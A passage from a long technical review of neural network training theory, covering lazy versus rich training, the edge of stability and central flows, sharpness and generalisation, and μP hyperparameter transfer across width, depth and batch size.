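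With a factor of 1/m, each of the 10,000 neurons must change its contribution by about 1 to produce the same change in the output. This required change doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the network learns new features even in the infinite limit, which is called rich training. The output starts close to zero, but this does no harm because it can still grow at a normal rate. Extending the same idea to networks of any depth led to the μP rules for widening a network.

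In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) proved that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant α, so infinite width is not what makes training lazy. Over a fixed training time, the distance the weights move shrinks in proportion to 1/α.

The two-weight network w₂w₁x can train in either way. Suppose the product w₂w₁ has to reach 1. If both weights start near 0.03, each has to grow about thirtyfold, and the kernel at x = 1, which is w₁² + w₂², rises from 0.002 to 2. If w₁ starts at 10 and w₂ at 0, w₂ only has to reach about 0.1, w₁ hardly moves, and the kernel goes from 100 to 100.02. The error then decays at a steady rate, without a plateau. The stepwise learning that Saxe and colleagues solved is therefore a feature of rich training and depends on starting with small weights.

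Chizat and colleagues illustrated the difference with a student and a teacher network. The teacher has three hidden neurons, each responding to a particular direction in the input, and the student trains to copy the teacher's outputs. In the version that Simon and colleagues reproduce, the inputs have two dimensions and the student has 200 neurons, with the output

(α/200) Σ aᵢ·max(wᵢ·x, 0).

With α = 0.1, the student's weights grew a lot and clustered around the teacher's directions, so the student had in effect learned the features that generated the data. With α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved and nothing in the student corresponded to the three teacher neurons.

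Chizat and colleagues' original version used 20 neurons and varied the size of the starting weights, which has a similar effect. Both students there reached almost zero training loss. In a larger version with 100-dimensional inputs, the lazier the training, the worse the student did on new inputs. This is a small, well-understood case of two models that agree on their training data and differ elsewhere, and a single number chosen before training decides which one appears. (It is only a difference in accuracy, which is a long way from a difference in values.)

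They also made standard image networks lazy by setting α to 10 million. On CIFAR-10, a widened VGG-11 network scored 61.7% on new images when lazy and 89.7% when trained normally. For a widened ResNet, the scores were 56.7% and 91.0%. Two older linear methods that learn no features had reached 82.3% and 84.2%. The lazy networks also did poorly on their training images, at 61.0% and 55.0%, so poor optimisation probably explains part of the gap. The paper cites a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. Still, it's hard to see how lazy training could explain why ordinary networks work so well.

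It may describe some later stages of training better. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model happens in a nearly linear regime. This would make sense if pre-training had already built most of the features that fine-tuning needs.

Theorists can also study the limit of infinite depth. In a residual network, each layer adds its result to a running total, which grows without bound as depth increases unless each layer's contribution shrinks. The total changes smoothly from layer to layer if the contributions scale as 1/depth, and drifts as though driven by random noise if they scale as 1/√depth. Simon and colleagues report that these choices lead to qualitatively different solutions in realistic architectures, including transformers (the kind of network behind language models), and that it is not yet clear which limit matters more.

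The order of the limits can also matter. A network with infinitely many weights and a fixed dataset can fit the data perfectly, so this limit can't describe how loss depends on model size. Theorists have to let the dataset and the network grow together, and track the ratio between them, to describe that dependence.

### Solvable models that stay nonlinear

Lazy networks don't learn features, deep linear networks can represent only linear functions, and neither analysis explains much about where the statistics of natural data come from. Theorists have therefore looked for models that are nonlinear in both the input and the weights but still simple enough to solve. Nearly all of these models use Gaussian inputs, which are random numbers with none of the structure of text or images.

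In multi-index models, a well-studied family of problems, the input has many dimensions but the right answer depends on only a few directions within it. Kernels handle these problems badly. *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime* (2022) explains that the NTK on a sphere treats all directions alike and so can't adapt to low-dimensional structure. By the budget argument, such a kernel in 1,000 dimensions must divide its budget equally among about 500,000 independent quadratic patterns. With 50,000 examples, none of these patterns can have a learnability above 0.1, even if the answer depends on a single direction.

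A network that moves its weights can find that direction and ignore the rest. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that, under generic assumptions, a two-layer network trained one layer at a time needs a number of examples proportional to the dimension. No method could improve on this by more than a constant factor. The proof starts from ordinary random weights, so the network finds the features through training. The result excludes targets with a certain staircase structure, and the paper leaves open whether it extends to them.

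This lets theorists prove that feature learning occurs in particular cases, rather than use the term only for whatever kernels lack. The cases are still narrow. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies networks whose neurons output max(w·x, 0), one of the most common nonlinearities. Theorists understand relatively well how a network learns to copy one such neuron. For two or more, according to the paper, earlier analyses either assume the network starts close to the answer or require exponentially many neurons.

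Another family of networks uses squaring in place of the usual nonlinearity. The output Σ(wᵢ·x)² depends on the weights only through the matrix Σwᵢwᵢᵀ, which makes the mathematics far easier. Simon and colleagues list several papers that derive the training dynamics and scaling laws of these networks exactly.

Similar mathematics now also applies to a simplified form of attention, the operation that lets a language model use information from other tokens when it processes a given one. Attention computes a score for each pair of tokens, xᵢᵀSxⱼ/√d, where S is a learned matrix and d is the number of dimensions in each token's vector. Xu, Sagitova and colleagues (2026) solved models of this kind for Gaussian tokens as d goes to infinity, in *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models*. In this limit, the loss depends on a small set of averages over S. The training dynamics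 are harder to solve because each average depends on a more complicated one, and so on without end. Xu and colleagues prove that keeping only the first few averages gives an error that shrinks exponentially with the number kept.

The most interesting result is that the way the model stores S affects how it learns. If it trains the entries of S directly, it can get stuck in a state where it has learned nothing about the target. If it stores S as WWᵀ, then under a mild condition it escapes after on the order of d² log d examples. Real transformers store S as UVᵀ, the product of two different matrices. Training then has a brief early phase in which one average changes quickly, and the model escapes on the same schedule only if this phase breaks the symmetry of the starting state. All three versions can compute closely related scores, but they learn differently, much as a two-layer linear network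 learns differently from a one-layer network.

However, removing the nonlinearity from attention can make a task seem to require depth when it doesn't. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) trains small attention models to copy a label from the one relevant token. Linear attention can't completely exclude the irrelevant tokens, so it needs more layers to do better. With the usual softmax nonlinearity, the attention scores grow during training until nearly all the attention falls on the relevant token, and one layer is enough to reach zero loss.

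Each of these models isolates one or two mechanisms, with data chosen to make the calculation possible.

### Are real networks nearly infinite?

All of the work on limits assumes that large finite networks behave roughly like infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. On this view, a real network is a coarse, noisy version of an infinite one, and its limited width and depth save computation but reduce performance. Weather models similarly divide the atmosphere into grid cells, and a finer grid approximates the continuous equations better.

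Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested part of this for width in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of increasing width under μP and checked whether the networks' behaviour stopped changing. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, networks only 128 channels wide had similar loss curves, internal representations and outputs on individual images to much wider ones for a full pass through the data. This took a width of about 512 on ImageNet, a harder image collection, and about 4,000 for a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. A width of 4,000 is within the range of real models, since GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

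On ImageNet and on text, the agreement weakened during training, with the narrowest networks falling behind first. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks didn't make up for the lack of width, so the difference is more than random noise. Since nobody can train an infinitely wide network, the researchers used their widest one as a stand-in. Their results show that the networks were converging as width increased. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that any particular theoretical limit describes what they were converging to.

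Simon and colleagues say the hypothesis would be refuted if someone showed that being finite brings a general benefit that can't be obtained in any other way. There is already a hint of such a benefit, since Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues found that wider networks sometimes did worse when trained repeatedly on the same data. But a defender could reply that stopping training earlier or penalising large weights would give a wide network the same benefit, and the words "in any other way" make that reply very hard to rule out.

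A more useful test might be whether width increases fast enough as training runs get longer and tasks get harder, because both raise the width a network needs to behave like an infinitely wide one. Developers increase all three together as they scale up, and we can't tell from the experiments of 2023 whether the largest models are getting closer to the infinite-width limit or further from it.

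## Can theory follow a real network through training?

The exact solutions described so far replace a real network with a simpler one, and most of them also assume the infinitely small steps of gradient flow. Another line of work keeps the real network and studies the effects of finite steps. It treats the loss as a surface with a slope and a curvature at every point, and ignores what the network is for. This approach has produced probably the best-tested quantitative account of how real networks train, although the networks are small and developers rarely use the training method.

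### The limit that curvature sets

Take a single weight θ with the loss ½aθ², where a is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is aθ, so one step of gradient descent gives

θ → θ − ηaθ = (1 − ηa)θ.

The error grows once the curvature a exceeds 2/η, because the factor (1 − ηa) is then below −1. With a learning rate of η = 0.02, the limit is 100. At a curvature of 99, the factor is −0.98, so the weight jumps across the minimum at every step but lands slightly closer each time. At 101, the factor is −1.02 and it lands slightly further away. After 100 steps, the error has shrunk to 13% of its original size at a curvature of 99 and grown sevenfold at 101.

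The loss of a network with many weights has different curvatures in different directions. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If the loss is quadratic and the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the weights diverge along the sharpest direction, whatever happens in the others.

A real network's loss is approximately quadratic near any given point. The usual advice was therefore to keep the learning rate η below 2/sharpness, and ideally at 1/sharpness. A standard theorem, the descent lemma, guarantees that every step lowers the loss if the sharpness stays below 2/η.

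### What real networks do

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during full-batch training, which calculates each gradient from the entire training set. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, trained on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it kept rising, a tendency they called progressive sharpening. Once it passed that value, the weights swung back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew, as they would on a quadratic. The loss spiked after about 215 steps.

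On a quadratic, the run would have blown up. Instead, the loss soon began to fall again, unevenly, and the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. They found it in eleven architectures trained on the same images with two different loss functions, in a transformer trained on text, and in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. (With cross-entropy, the −log p loss that language models use, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training.)

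This contradicted the textbook account because the descent lemma no longer applies above the limit, and the loss did rise on many steps. Staying below the limit is possible but very slow. When a VGG image network was trained with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, it took 329. A fixed learning rate also easily beat the supposedly ideal rule of resetting the learning rate to 1/sharpness at every step.

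Cohen, Kaur and colleagues credit Jastrzębski and colleagues with conjecturing the pattern for full-batch training in 2020 without running any full-batch experiments. The tests with momentum are more demanding. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next, and β sets how much. For a quadratic, the limit becomes (2 + 2β)/η with Polyak momentum and (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) with Nesterov momentum, two common versions. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, Polyak momentum raises the limit from 200 to 380, while Nesterov momentum lowers it to about 136. In runs with several values of β, the sharpness rose to the calculated limit for each version and levelled off there.

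Lowering the learning rate partway through a run also had the expected effect. Cutting it from 2/200 to 2/300 raised the limit from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately started rising again until it reached the new limit. Simon and colleagues class the edge of stability as a simple empirical law, like Boyle's law for gases or Hooke's law for springs. That seems right for 2021, when researchers could say where the sharpness would settle but not what kept it there.

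### Why the swings don't blow up

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the explanation in a term that the quadratic approximation leaves out. A loss with two weights, x and c, is enough to show how it works:

L = ½cx² − 50c.

This surface is a valley with its floor at x = 0. The curvature across the valley is c, and the floor gets lower as c increases, so moving downhill along the floor leads to a narrower part of the valley. (Progressive sharpening is therefore built into the example.) With η = 0.02, each step of gradient descent gives

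x → (1 − 0.02c)x and c → c + 1 − 0.01x².

Starting near the floor, the weights go through a cycle:

1. While x is tiny, c rises by 1 per step.
2. Once c passes 50, x changes sign at every step but keeps shrinking. Once c passes 100, the swings grow.
3. When x reaches 10 in either direction, the x² term cancels the rise in c. If x reaches 20, c falls by 3 per step.
4. Once c is back below 100, x shrinks, and c eventually starts rising again.

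The swings correct themselves because the downhill direction high on the valley's walls points partly towards the wider end of the valley. Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilization, and they derived equations of the same form for a general loss. Their equations replace the example's constants with two measurable quantities, the strength of progressive sharpening and the rate at which sharpness changes as the weights move. A change of variables turns the simplest version into the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predator and prey populations that rise and fall in turn.

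A real network has many other directions in which the weights can keep moving downhill during these cycles, so the loss still falls in the long run. Overall, gradient descent comes close to minimising the loss under the constraint that the sharpness can't exceed 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the loss, their equations follow gradient descent with small errors for a limited number of steps. They tested the equations on two small image networks and a two-layer transformer, and the predicted loss and sharpness closely matched the measured values through the cycles. In some other experiments, particularly with logistic loss, one of the assumptions failed and they needed a more general version of the equations.

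The proof covers only one direction at the limit. In practice several usually reach it, one after another, and their swings then interact chaotically. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the problem in a different way, by constructing a simple function with the same behaviour. The paper rigorously explains why the function's final sharpness is close to 2/η, but the function isn't a realistic network.

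### Following the average

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, stopped trying to follow each swing and calculated the average path instead. Let w be the average position of the weights, S(w) the sharpness there, and σ² the average squared size of the swings along the sharpest direction. The swings to either side cancel in the average, but their squares don't, so the average gradient is approximately

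∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w).

The weights therefore move, on average, as though the loss included a penalty on sharpness:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

The size of the swings is still unknown at this point. Cohen, Damian and colleagues found it by using the observation that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value of σ² keeps it there when it would otherwise rise:

σ² = 2(−∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖².

In the valley example, this gives σ² = 100, or swings of size 10, the size at which c stops rising. The resulting equation is called a central flow. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow. If several directions are at the limit, a matrix replaces σ² and similar conditions determine it.

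The tests of central flows covered three optimisers and six architectures. The optimisers were gradient descent, RMSProp (the popular optimiser Adam without momentum), and a simplified RMSProp that uses one step size for all the weights. The architectures included convolutional networks, transformers and the newer sequence model Mamba. The image networks trained on part of CIFAR-10, and the others learned to sort sequences. In each test, the optimiser and its central flow started from the same weights and ran side by side.

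In one run, a vision transformer reached the limit in one direction at around step 2,900 and in a second at around step 3,600. Gradient flow drifted far from the real weights after step 2,900 or so, but the central flow stayed close throughout. The central flow also correctly gave the average size of the swings in each direction, though the individual swings looked erratic. Across the experiments, central flows generally matched the smoothed loss curves and the networks' outputs. The evidence is mostly in plots, so the accuracy is hard to summarize in a single number.

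The theory also explains why a jagged loss curve can hide steady progress. For gradient descent with one direction at the limit, the average measured loss is the loss at w plus σ²/η. The loss at w provably never rises along the central flow, but σ²/η rises and falls with the swings.

At the edge of stability, the actual step size of the simplified RMSProp settles at 2/S(w), the largest stable value, whatever learning rate the developer has chosen. Raising the learning rate only strengthens the penalty on sharpness. A stronger penalty can slow training at first, but it leads the weights to flatter regions where the optimiser can take longer steps. When Cohen, Damian and colleagues removed the penalty from the flow and kept the same rule for step size, training was slower in the long run. I think this result is better evidence of understanding than another match between predicted and measured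 curves, because the effect is hard to see in the optimiser's update rule.

No constant in the flow is fitted to the run it describes, so the match could easily have failed. However, the derivation takes the limit of 2/η from observation. Calculating the flow also requires repeatedly finding the sharpest directions and how their curvature changes, which is practical only for small networks and datasets. Developers therefore can't yet use the theory to forecast a large run with little compute. The flow becomes less accurate at high learning rates, after large spikes, and in networks with abrupt nonlinearities such as max(w·x, 0). It also tends to be less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error.

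*Edge Flow* (2026) tries to recover some of the detail that averaging removes. In a real run, the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then oscillates around it with shrinking swings, whereas the central flow holds it exactly at 2/η. Edge Flow has a separate equation for the size of the swings, so their size lags behind the sharpness and the model reproduces the overshoot. In a test on a convolutional network, though, the two flows stayed closer to each other than either did to the real weights. The extra equation seems to improve the description of the oscillations more than the prediction of the weights.

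### From full batches to language models

Nobody has explained why sharpness rises in realistic networks in the first place. Damian and colleagues assume that it does, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues take it from observation. The rise is smaller in wide networks, in shallow ones and on easy tasks. In the infinite-width limit of lazy training it disappears entirely, because the curvature then stays fixed, so the neural tangent kernel can't explain it. (How the learning rate should change with width is a separate question.)

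The other big gap is between full-batch training and ordinary training in small batches. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that with small batches the sharpness doesn't always settle, and nobody could calculate a value for it from the hyperparameters. Larger learning rates and smaller batches still lead to lower sharpness. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) extends the theory to small-batch training with equations for the spread of the weights and for the curvature, including corrections for batch noise. The central flow is a limiting case of these equations.

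Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation in large language models, so *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) introduces a measure of curvature that takes less. It reports both progressive sharpening and the edge of stability in OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. This makes it less likely that the edge of stability is peculiar to small networks. The paper doesn't test whether a central flow would predict the path that such a model takes.

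The simple rule may also need changing for newer optimisers. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies Muon, an optimiser that treats a layer's weights as a matrix, on language models with between 22 million and 1 billion parameters. In the 130-million-parameter model, a version of sharpness adapted to Muon approached 2/η while the learning rate was constant, but the steps stopped lowering the loss at a considerably smaller curvature. These two values are the same along the sharpest direction for full-batch gradient descent on a quadratic, but researchers would need to track them separately here.

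### Do flatter solutions generalise better?

The theory would help explain generalisation if high learning rates keep sharpness low and flatter solutions do better on new data. Damian and colleagues find this plausible. They cite earlier work that associated both lower sharpness and higher learning rates with better generalisation, and in their own experiment full-batch gradient descent generalised better at high learning rates. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues state that they do not claim sharpness is connected to generalisation.

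The two-weight network w₂w₁x gives a reason to doubt that low sharpness is what makes a solution generalise. Suppose it trains on one example, with input 1 and correct output 1. Any weights with w₂w₁ = 1 fit perfectly, and the sharpness at such a solution is w₁² + w₂². This is 2 if both weights are 1, and 100.01 if w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. With η = 0.02, gradient descent could settle at the first solution but not at the second, whose sharpness is just over the limit of 2/η = 100. Yet both solutions compute the same function, so they do equally well on every new input despite their different sharpness.

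Sharpness might still be informative about the solutions that training usually reaches, since these may not be a random sample of such rescaled copies. A correlation with learning rate can't show whether it is, because changing the learning rate changes the whole path of training, and any of the resulting changes could be responsible for the better generalisation.

Lowering the sharpness directly is a better test. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which reduces the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. Language models often lose some of what they learned in pre-training when developers fine-tune them. Models pre-trained with this method had a better trade-off between learning new material and forgetting old. Higher learning rates in pre-training and a shorter final period of lowering the learning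 rate had similar benefits. The models with lower sharpness were also more robust to random noise in their weights and to quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory.

These results are useful, but they mostly concern changes to the weights. Moving the weights a distance d from a minimum, along a direction of curvature a, raises the loss by about ½ad². A move of 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.5 at a curvature of 100 but only 0.05 at a curvature of 10, so it isn't surprising that flatter models degrade less under fine-tuning and rounding. The formula doesn't cover generalisation, which is about how a model performs on new inputs while its weights stay the same.

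## Can theory say how to train a larger model from a smaller one?

Curvature limits the learning rate, but it doesn't tell developers which rate to choose for a model they haven't trained yet. The best rate for a smaller model can be badly wrong for a larger one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between 256 and 8,192 neurons per layer. The narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results on the widest network or made its training diverge.

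The main Olmo 3 run cost about $2.75 million, so trying ten learning rates in full-length runs would have cost more than $27 million. Developers therefore tune a small version of the model, called a proxy, and need a rule for converting its settings to suit the large one. Maximal update parameterization (μP) provides such a rule for each kind of layer.

### How far one update moves a layer

A neuron in a hidden layer of width n receives n inputs xⱼ, each of size about 1, and computes the sum Σwⱼxⱼ. The starting weights are random, so the terms partly cancel. Weights with variance 1/n, or typical size 1/√n, give a sum of size about 1 at any width.

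The terms of an update don't cancel. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step. The gradient for wⱼ is δxⱼ, where δ is how fast the loss rises with the neuron's sum. To reduce the loss on this input, each weight moves by η in the direction opposite to the sign of δxⱼ. The sum then changes by

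−sign(δ)·η·Σ|xⱼ|,

which has a size of about ηn.

With η = 0.001, one step changes the sum by about 0.26 at a width of 256 and by about 4.1 at a width of 4,096. The sum has a size of about 1, so in the wider network a single step changes it by several times its own size. Dividing η by 16, the ratio of the widths, brings the change back to about 0.26. If η fell faster than 1/n, the change would shrink toward zero as the network widened, and the layer would stop learning features.

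Dividing the learning rate by 16 throughout the model would cause a different problem. The first layer of a language model stores a list of n numbers for each token, called its embedding. The model looks up this list without summing over it, so one step changes each number by about η at any width. A rate that fell with width would leave the embeddings of a wide model almost untrained, and μP therefore gives each kind of layer its own rule:

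| Weights | Starting variance | Adam learning rate | From width 256 to 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | fixed | fixed | no change |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n | both divided by 16 |
| Output | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n | variance divided by 256, rate by 16 |

The output weights start smaller because they become correlated with the features they multiply, and a sum of n correlated terms grows like n instead of √n. For the same reason, μP divides attention scores by the number of dimensions d instead of the usual √d.

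These rules depend on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent, the hidden layers keep the same learning rate at every width. With one version of Muon, according to *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026), the hidden layers' learning rate falls as 1/√n, where n is the width, so the same 16-fold increase in width divides it by 4.

The argument so far shows only that updates stay a reasonable size. To show that the *best* learning rate carries over, theorists use the infinite-width limit. They write the learning rate as η₀·nᶜ and ask which exponents c lead to a useful limit. Simon and colleagues recount that every choice for which training neither blows up nor stalls leads to either lazy or rich training, and that μP gives the rich kind. If the curve of final loss against η₀ converges as the network widens, its lowest point should converge too.

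Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of n random numbers, each with variance 1, multiplied by a constant c. If the best result has a standard deviation of 2, the best c is 2/√n, which is 0.125 for n = 256 and about 0.031 for n = 4,096. Anyone tuning c directly must therefore retune it for each n. If they write c as α/√n and tune α instead, the best value is 2 for every n.

### The GPT-3 test

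The largest test in *Tensor Programs V* used GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The target was a version with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues shrank the width to 256, which gave a proxy with about 40 million parameters, and tried random combinations of settings on it. They then used the best combination to train the target, which they had not tuned directly. The search took 7% as much computation as pre-training the target.

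They compared the result with the published GPT-3 scores and with their own re-run of the 6.7-billion model using the original settings. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HellaSwag whether it can choose a sensible continuation. The scores are percentages:

| Test | 6.7B with μP | 6.7B re-run | 6.7B published | 13B published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, no examples given | 73.5 | 70.8 | 70.3 | 72.5 |
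| LAMBADA, a few examples | 74.7 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 81.3 |
| HellaSwag, no examples given | 72.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| HellaSwag, a few examples | 72.4 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 71.3 |

Across the full set of tests, the μP model was comparable to the published model with 13 billion parameters. But some of its improvement over the re-run may come from other differences between the two. By mistake, the re-run represented token positions differently from the μP model. The μP model also kept diverging until Yang and colleagues trained it with higher-precision arithmetic than the re-run. And since they trained the target with only one set of transferred settings, the test shows that those settings were good, but not that they were the best available.

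A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation is more convincing. The target model had 40 million parameters and the proxy had 4 million. Yang and colleagues compared tuning the proxy with tuning the target directly, giving both methods the same amount of computation and repeating each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with the proxy and 35.00 with direct tuning. The proxy searches were also more consistent, with a lower quartile of 35.27 against 33.62. When the researchers copied the proxy's settings to the target without μP, training diverged.

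These results count as prediction because the rules fixed how the settings should change before anyone trained the target model. Yang and colleagues justified transfer across width by theory, but they had only experimental evidence for transfer across depth, batch size and training time. They didn't expect the settings for weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) or other methods of preventing memorisation to transfer, because the best settings depend on the data as well as the model.

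### Depth

Adding layers raises a similar problem. Each layer's contribution has to shrink as the number of layers L grows, so theorists scale it by 1/L^α. Going from 2 layers to 128 shrinks each layer's contribution by a factor of 8 if α = 0.5 and by 64 if α = 1.

The theory didn't settle which value of α to use. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one earlier analysis had concluded that settings couldn't transfer across depth for any α and that 0.5 worked best in practice, while another favoured α = 1 for very deep networks. Dey and colleagues tested both values on language models with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate and starting variance stayed the same across depths only with α = 1, a version they named CompleteP. For models with 1.9 billion parameters, CompleteP reached the same loss as μP with 11.8% less computation when each method used its best model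 shape, and with 34.4% less at 179 layers.

Their explanation is that with α = 0.5, layers can become partly lazy as the network deepens, so extra layers add less than they should. They formulated the requirement that rules this out after seeing that α = 1 worked. Theory had narrowed the choice to two values of α, and they chose between them by experiment.

Plain μP can fail when depth changes. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a μP learning rate on a 12-layer CIFAR model and used it on ImageNet. The learning rate transferred well across width at that depth, but a substantially deeper model underfitted. That test also changed the dataset, which μP is not designed to handle, and the paper was comparing μP with its own method.

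New architectures also need new derivations. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) derived rules for grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share some of their weights to save memory. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) did the same for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. Its settings transferred across width, number of experts and expert size, as long as the amount of training data and the fraction of experts in use stayed the same.

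### Batch size and length of training

The usual rule for plain gradient descent on small batches is to change the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Two steps at rate η, each on 100 examples, move the weights about as far as one step at 2η on 200 examples, as long as the gradient hardly changes between the two steps. Theorists later derived this rule by treating training as a continuous path with random noise.

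For Adam, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times larger needs a rate only twice as high. A larger batch has less noise in its gradient. When noise dominates, Adam divides by a number about half as large, which doubles its step in the useful direction. Combined with the doubled rate, this makes that step four times larger, in proportion to the batch.

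Neither rule determines which batch size to use. Larger batches need fewer steps, so training can finish sooner, but beyond some point they waste computation. In a simple model that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018, training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples. Developers can go above this size to finish sooner or below it to save computation.

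Transferring settings to longer training runs is harder. Yang and colleagues found that settings carried over to longer runs in small experiments, but *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) reports that the best settings need a further correction to transfer across amounts of training data. This gap is serious because developers usually give larger models more data. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) cite recent evidence that the benefit of μP comes mainly early in training, and that developers have to adjust weight decay to extend it.

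### Why a small proxy is enough

A proof about infinite width doesn't explain why a proxy of width 256 should be informative, which Yang and colleagues called a theoretical puzzle. The proxy must be wide enough for its best learning rate to be nearly right for the target, but if it were also wide enough to match the target's loss, there would be no reason to train the target.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) gives a condition for when transfer is useful. Suppose the loss at width n differs from its infinite-width value by about n^(−a), and the best learning rate differs from its own limit by about n^(−b). The loss is roughly quadratic near the best rate, so an error of n^(−b) in the rate raises the loss by only about n^(−2b). Transfer is useful if this increase shrinks faster than the n^(−a) loss gap, which requires b > a/2. With a = b = 1, for example,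 making a network 16 times wider shrinks the loss gap by a factor of 16 and the increase from using the wrong rate by a factor of 256.

μP doesn't guarantee that the condition holds, and the paper constructs simple examples where it can fail. The rigorous results are for very simple networks. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) credits Hayou with proving that the best rate converges in deep linear networks trained on full batches, but points out that convergence alone doesn't make transfer fast. It also describes the theory for long training runs as limited.

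Sharpness may partly explain why learning rates transfer in real networks. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites work by Noci and colleagues showing that sharpness stays very consistent across widths under μP. Because of the 2/η limit, networks with similar sharpness can be trained at similar learning rates. The highest usable rate would therefore transfer, and the best rate is often not far below it.

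*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) attributes nearly all of μP's benefit to the embedding layer's higher learning rate. Kalra and Barkeshli used AdamW, a common version of Adam, and added the differences between μP and the standard settings one at a time. Raising only the embedding rate in proportion to width made standard training much smoother and improved transfer. This fits the original argument, which implied that a single rate that falls with width would train the embeddings too slowly. It also suggests that much of the rest of μP matters little in practice. Kalra and Barkeshli call the existing theory inadequate to explain why μP does so well.

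### Do developers use it?

Published reports show that at least some developers of language models use the theory, contrary to what some sceptics claim. These sceptics also think engineers could have found μP by trial and error.

*Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models with 0.5 to 34 billion parameters, which combine attention with another kind of layer called a state space model. The Falcon team said in its announcement that it used μP transfer for the whole series, and that this greatly reduced experimentation and let it train six models in parallel.

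μP specifies how each layer's settings should change with model size, but not their values at the base size. At that size, the Falcon team divided the weights into 35 groups and tuned a separate multiplier for each by experiment. They also used some of the multipliers to suppress sudden spikes in the loss.

*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters in total. Its developers searched for the best settings on a proxy of width 768, then converted them for the target's width of 6,144, dividing the hidden-layer learning rate by 8. The conversion rules come from related work on standard parameterization. They match μP for the embedding and hidden layers, but they reduce the output layer's starting variance by a factor of 8, where μP would reduce it by 64. The developers kept depth, batch size and the fraction of experts in use fixed during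 the transfer, which is close to the case that theory covers best.

Researchers have also used the method outside language modeling. *Toto 2.0* (2026) applied a variant of μP to models that forecast series of measurements over time, tuning one model with 10 million parameters and reusing its settings at five larger sizes.

The strongest evidence for trial over theory comes from Zhou and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They trained mixture-of-experts models with between 550 million and 3 billion parameters at various learning rates and fitted a formula to the best ones:

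η = 38.4588 · N^(−0.2219) · D^(−0.3509),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Ten times more parameters cuts the rate to about 60% of its former value, and ten times more data cuts it to about 45%. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the formula's rate and once with settings transferred by μP. The formula's models did consistently better on two collections of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese.

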